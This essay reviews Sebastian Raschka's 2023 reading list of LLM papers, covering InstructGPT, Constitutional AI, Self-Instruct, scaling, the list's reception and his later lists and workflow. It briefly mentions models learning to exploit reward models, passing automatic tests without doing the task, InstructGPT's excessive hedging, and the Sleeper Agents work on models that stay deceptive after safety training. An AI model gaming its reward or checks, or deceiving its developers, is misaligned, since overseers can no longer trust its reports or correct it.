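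Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and in 71% (±4) when GPT-3 received a few examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of the test prompts came from customers who were already using InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts written for GPT-3. Training the InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had spent training GPT-3. For people who wanted answers to requests, this extra training was a far better use of computation than building a larger model.

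*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced part of the human feedback with a written list of principles. In the first phase, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to draw out harmful text. It then criticizes its answer against a principle and rewrites it, repeating this several times, and the team fine-tunes a pretrained model on the final versions. In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the better one according to a principle. The team trains a reward model on these choices, then uses reinforcement learning as for InstructGPT.

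Crowdworkers preferred the Constitutional AI assistant to assistants trained with human labels for harmfulness. When it refused a request, it explained its objections, whereas earlier models had often just avoided the question. Raschka's description of the method as working "instead of direct human supervision" is too strong, because Bai and colleagues dropped human labels only for harmlessness and kept them for helpfulness.

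In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time and had it write new ones, followed by inputs and answers. They filtered out instructions too similar to existing ones and added the rest to the pool from which they drew the next examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting set of about 52,000 instructions. On a benchmark of unseen tasks, its score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT model.

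In a sample of 200 instructions from the training data, each with one worked example, only 54% were correct in every part. The large gain suggests that GPT-3 mainly had to learn the form of a request and its answer, which it could pick up even from flawed examples. Raschka concludes that Self-Instruct does not outperform methods that use RLHF. But the version of InstructGPT in the main comparison was trained on human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, so the small gap between its score and Self-Instruct's is little evidence about RLHF.

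### What "alignment" means here

Raschka says this training aims to make models "more helpful" and reduce "misinformation and harmful language". Alignment in this list therefore means getting a model to follow instructions, be useful and avoid harm. Ouyang and colleagues are more specific about whose preferences count, saying they aligned GPT-3 mostly to those of their contractors and themselves, not to "human values" in general. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

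None of the main entries is about models that deceive their developers, supervising models more capable than their supervisors, or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, though the papers do touch on these subjects. The first motive Bai and colleagues give is using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, because some may match or exceed human abilities. Raschka's summary doesn't mention this motive. Biderman and colleagues chose one feature of Pythia's design partly to make interpretability research easier. Ouyang and colleagues say they could not measure honesty, which would require comparing a model's answers with its beliefs, so they checked whether the answers were true instead. They also write that their approach does not directly address the problems specific to superhuman systems.

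Raschka was writing a short introduction for practitioners, most of whom wanted to know how developers had turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. The three papers explain that well, and a list of ten or nineteen entries has to leave out whole fields. But a newcomer could conclude that alignment is a final step that developers already know how to do. Raschka could have prevented this without adding a paper, by including a sentence about the open problems that Ouyang and colleagues describe.

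### Did pretraining reach a ceiling?

Raschka opens the alignment group by saying that "we have reached a ceiling" with the usual kinds of pretraining, though he adds "it seems". He may have meant that more pretraining alone would not produce a good assistant. His next sentence, which is about helpfulness, supports that reading, and so does the contractors' preference for the small InstructGPT model over GPT-3. If he meant capability, the claim was doubtful even in 2023, because the Chinchilla paper, in the group just before, reports a clear gain from better pretraining with the same amount of compute.

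In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) reports "no sign of progress saturating or slowing down", so he no longer saw a ceiling on capability. He still thought that scale alone did little for the experience of using a model. He writes that scaling worked at the start of 2025 but had hardly changed how models behaved in practice, except for OpenAI's o1, which wrote out its reasoning before answering.

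Much of the progress in 2025 came from a new training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, describes it as the major addition to the previously standard recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning on demonstrations and RLHF. The reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, Karpathy says this stage gave so much capability for its cost that developers used computation meant for pretraining on it. Models stayed about the same size while the reinforcement learning runs became much longer. Additional spending had become more useful in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, but this doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working.

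In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) compared Gopher with their smaller models on 152 tasks and found gains of over 25% on about half of them. Gains were smaller in mathematics, logic and common sense, and the team thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs on certain mathematical and logical tasks. On high-school mathematics, Gopher scored 23.7%, slightly worse than guessing. Chinchilla later improved on this by dividing the compute budget better between model size and training data, but still reached only 31.9%.

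Language models have since become strong at mathematics, but Rae and colleagues wrote about scale alone, so this doesn't refute them. Their tests also gave the model little chance to show reasoning, because every task except plain text prediction was multiple choice, and the model only assigned a probability to each option without writing out any working. Models that learn from checkable rewards break a problem into intermediate steps, and each step adds computation when the model answers. According to the aggregator daily.dev, Raschka's 2025 review has a separate part on this "inference-scaling" and predicts that training with checkable rewards will spread beyond mathematics and code. The 2023 list doesn't prepare a reader for either development.

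### How feedback training looks now

Checkable rewards supplemented human feedback rather than replacing it, since no program can check whether a letter is tactful. The main doubt about RLHF is that a model learns to score well with the reward model, which only approximates what people want. Ouyang and colleagues already saw a mild case. They had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions. For example, it replied that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

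The penalty in the third step of InstructGPT's training limits how far a model can exploit errors in the reward model, but it does not correct those errors. Checkable rewards have a similar weakness, because a model can pass an automatic test without doing the task the test is meant to measure.

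## How the list spread and what Raschka published after it

Raschka dates the first version of the list to 7 February 2023 in *Large Language Models*, the index of articles on his website. Towards AI recommended it about a week later, and the Swarma Club's translation probably followed within the month. Nobody seems to have published a count of the list's readers from those weeks.

Better figures are available from Raschka's newsletter, but only for the enlarged version. In late November 2026, the newsletter's "Top" page showed 981 likes, 52 comments and 55 reshares for the article. Only three of the twelve posts on that page had more likes, though the article was the oldest of the twelve and had had the most time to collect them.

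The newsletter had over 56,000 subscribers in May 2024, and by May 2026 Raschka put its readership at more than 150,000. Because the first figure counts subscribers and the second counts readers, the audience may have grown less than it appears. The article's likes have accumulated over three and a half years and can include some from people who subscribed as late as 2026. Many people also read without clicking anything, so the total doesn't show how many people read the article, let alone any of the papers.

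### Who passed it on

The Swarma Club introduced its translation of Raschka's list by asking which papers the shortest possible reading list on LLMs should contain, and described the ten papers on it as milestones. Below the translation was an advertisement for a reading group that Zhang Jiang of Beijing Normal University and several colleagues had set up to study the technology behind ChatGPT and look for its weaknesses. The group was to meet on Friday evenings. It is unknown whether it read the papers on Raschka's list.

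A long GitHub guide for people who want to quickly learn about language models includes the list as a good chronological selection of important papers. It starts with videos, illustrated articles and code, so readers who follow it in order have some preparation before they reach Raschka's list.

Santhosh Thottingal, a developer who works on software for the Indian language Malayalam, puts the list first in his notes on LLMs and advises starting with it. *Reading List*, a personal study page, has it third among its links on LLMs. That page also includes the DeepSeek-R1 paper from January 2025, so Raschka's article was still on it two years after it came out.

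ephektikoi shared the article in *Crosspost* on Substack, which also hosts Ahead of AI, and added a summary of the papers that stops after the thirteenth entry, the survey of efficient fine-tuning methods. The summary therefore omits Chinchilla and all three alignment papers, including the part about how developers turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT.

Searches found no discussion of the 2023 list on Hacker News or Reddit, two large discussion sites, and no university course that assigned it. The blog page includes a ready-made citation for academic papers, but it is unclear how often anyone has used it.

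Most of the comments under the newsletter version are thanks, but a few readers made requests. One wanted a similar list for computer vision, and another wanted an article on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without further training. Others "voted" for standalone articles alongside the regular newsletter, which suggests that Raschka had asked whether readers wanted them. He later published many, and they now fill the "Top" page. The closest article there to the computer vision request is *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, from November 2024, about models that also process images.

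### Other lists and the beginner's problem

Eleven months after Raschka's first version, Eugene Yan published *Language Modeling Reading List (to Start Your Paper Club)*, which has 51 readings, about a year's worth for a group that meets weekly. It includes seven of the ten main papers on Raschka's February list and eleven of the nineteen in his newsletter version.

Yan's longer list fills most of the gaps in Raschka's. It includes GPT-2, GPT-3, T5 and two readings on mixture-of-experts models. It also puts the 2020 scaling paper by Kaplan and colleagues directly before Chinchilla and gives each team's advice on how to use ten times as much computation, so a newcomer can see in two lines what Chinchilla corrected. Raschka has no entries on retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, but Yan has six.

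But Yan explains much less than Raschka, giving each reading one sentence, usually a joke on the title *Attention Is All You Need*. The sentence for LoRA, "One rank is all you need", reminds people who have read the paper of its main idea but means almost nothing to anyone else. This hardly matters in a weekly group, where the members explain the papers to one another. Most of Raschka's readers are probably working alone and need his longer summaries.

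Machine Learning Mastery's *A Beginner’s Reading List for Large Language Models for 2026* contains none of Raschka's papers. Its first block has a free e-book on the foundations of LLMs by Tong Xiao and Jingbo Zhu, a course of programming notebooks by Pere Martra, and a textbook on language processing by Dan Jurafsky and James H. Martin. The second block covers scaling and adapting models, and the third is a mix of studies on subjects such as cybersecurity and education. Beginners get explanations written for teaching and code they can run, which research papers rarely provide, but one reader still asked in the comments whether a basic course in machine learning should come first.

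In November 2023, a critic in an online discussion objected to a comparable list of papers, Oxen.ai's *Reading List For Andrej Karpathy’s “Intro to Large Language Models” Video*. The critic said most of the papers were so technical that anyone able to understand them had probably already read them, and compared reading the 2017 transformer paper to reading Einstein on general relativity, which is interesting as history but a slow way to learn. The critic recommended a 2021 survey of transformers instead and advised skipping everything written before 2020.

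Another participant replied that they had given a similarly dense list to new colleagues with doctorates in chemistry at a drug startup, and that within two weeks these colleagues knew the theory and vocabulary they needed. This is only one anecdote, about people with a strong background in physics. But Raschka was writing for much the same kind of reader, trained people new to LLMs who could read the papers but may have had no reason to before.

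The objection seems right for complete beginners, though the introductory resources Raschka names would help them. His summaries help people choose what to read, but he leaves terms such as "autoregressive" and "intrinsic dimension" unexplained. Raschka later told a reader that the best way to really understand AI is to implement a model, and suggested his book on building one from scratch. That is probably better advice for a beginner who can program than any list of papers.

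The advice to skip everything before 2020 goes too far, because it would remove seven of the nineteen entries, including all five architecture papers from February and the 1991 paper, whose approach is back in use in open models.

### From nineteen explained papers to hundreds of bookmarks

Raschka has since published four more lists, all with the main title *LLM Research Papers*. For the first, in 2024, he had planned to discuss his highlights of the year, but a serious injury kept him from working at a computer. He instead published his running list of bookmarked papers, in date order and without explanations. It has 41 papers for January alone, more than twice as many as the whole 2023 article.

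Some of these papers follow up on papers from the 2023 list, including LoRA+ and an attempt to replicate Chinchilla's scaling analysis. *Sleeper Agents*, about models that remain deceptive after safety training, covers a subject the earlier list left out. But Raschka gives only dates, titles and links, so readers must already know why a paper matters. When one reader asked how to get through the list with a full-time job, he advised against trying to read everything and suggested picking two or three interesting titles from each month. He had read only a fraction of the list himself, at roughly two to five papers a week.

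Raschka had called his bookmarks "just a list". On New Year's Day 2025, the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin republished them under a less cautious title, *每月都有重磅研究,2024全年值得一读的论文都在这了*, or roughly "Major research every month: all the papers worth reading from 2024 are here".

Raschka continued to explain individual papers. In January 2025, he published *Noteworthy AI Research Papers of 2024 (Part One)*, which discusses one paper for each month from January to June 2024. A second part brought the total to twelve. He calls his selection criteria "admittedly subjective". These two articles are closer to the 2023 list than anything he has published under the title *LLM Research Papers*.

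Readers of Raschka's 2024 bookmarks kept asking him to organize them by topic instead of date. He organized his July 2025 list, *LLM Research Papers*, by topic, and it has over 200 papers from the first half of that year. Readers of veekaybee's *Normcore LLM Reads*, a 2023 list already organized by topic, had asked her to add dates. She replied that she had deliberately picked things she thought wouldn't age. Dates show how ideas developed, and topics make a paper easier to find. The free part of Raschka's July list uses both, with papers in date order under each topic. It has 67 papers on training reasoning models.

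Raschka presented the two lists for 2025 as extras for paying subscribers. In the second, from December, Raschka (2025) says that he skimmed the abstracts but "only read a very small fraction" of the papers. It is a catalogue of papers that looked interesting, whereas he had evidently read the ones he recommended in 2023. Beginners lose little by not being able to see it. The comments on the July list, which Raschka limits to paying subscribers, are a greater loss, because in 2023 a reader pointed out his mistake about BERT in a public comment.

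Raschka (2026) says he keeps making the lists because, while working on an article or a lecture, he often remembers seeing a relevant paper but has trouble finding it again. He admits that the list for January to May 2026 leans toward his own current work. It has new categories for agents and coding agents. He has also brought back some explanation, opening the first category with several paragraphs on recent designs. He picks one must-read there, the report on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, because it is detailed and describes a model already in use. Alignment, one of the three main headings in 2023, is not a category in 2025 or 2026, although there are categories for reinforcement learning.

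| List | Published | Order | Free to read in the newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, newsletter version | April 2023 | three groups, partly by date | all |
| 2024 | December 2024 | date | all |
| January to June 2025 | July 2025 | seven topics | introduction and part of the first topic |
| July to December 2025 | December 2025 | nine topics | introduction |
| January to May 2026 | June 2026 | ten topics | introduction and first topic |

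The 2026 list had 96 likes in Raschka's archive in November 2026, less than a tenth as many as the 2023 article. It was also much newer and mostly behind a paywall, so the gap doesn't prove that readers prefer explained papers. A copy of the Hacker News submission of Raschka's list shows one point and no comments.

### Reading the code as well as the report

*My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*, from April 2026, describes how Raschka studies a new model. He still starts with the official technical report, but he finds papers "often less detailed than they used to be", especially those from companies that release open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). So he also checks the published settings and code.

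His slides for a keynote that month at PyCon DE, a German conference for Python programmers, list the steps in order (Raschka, 2026). He follows the news, reads the technical report and looks at the model's page on Hugging Face, where most developers publish open models. He then opens config.json, a short file of settings such as the number of layers, and compares the design with one he already knows.

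PyCon DE's description of Raschka's talk *From Scratch to Scale* uses Google's Gemma 3 as an example. One feature to look for is sliding window attention, in which each token attends only to nearby text. Raschka then rebuilds the model layer by layer and compares its output with the Hugging Face version's. This is a strong check because a mistake about the design would usually change the output. In *Implementing LLM Architectures From Scratch*, he adds that comparing code is often the fastest way to tell a real design change from a new name for an old design.

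Raschka compared a paper with its code in his 2023 entry on layer normalization. He now recommends doing this regularly, and does much of it by hand because he thinks people learn more that way.

The method works best for architecture. Settings and code for running a model don't show what text its developers trained it on or which answers they rewarded, so papers such as the one on InstructGPT are still necessary. As Raschka says, the method also doesn't really apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose parameters and design details are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot use it to settle whether GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.
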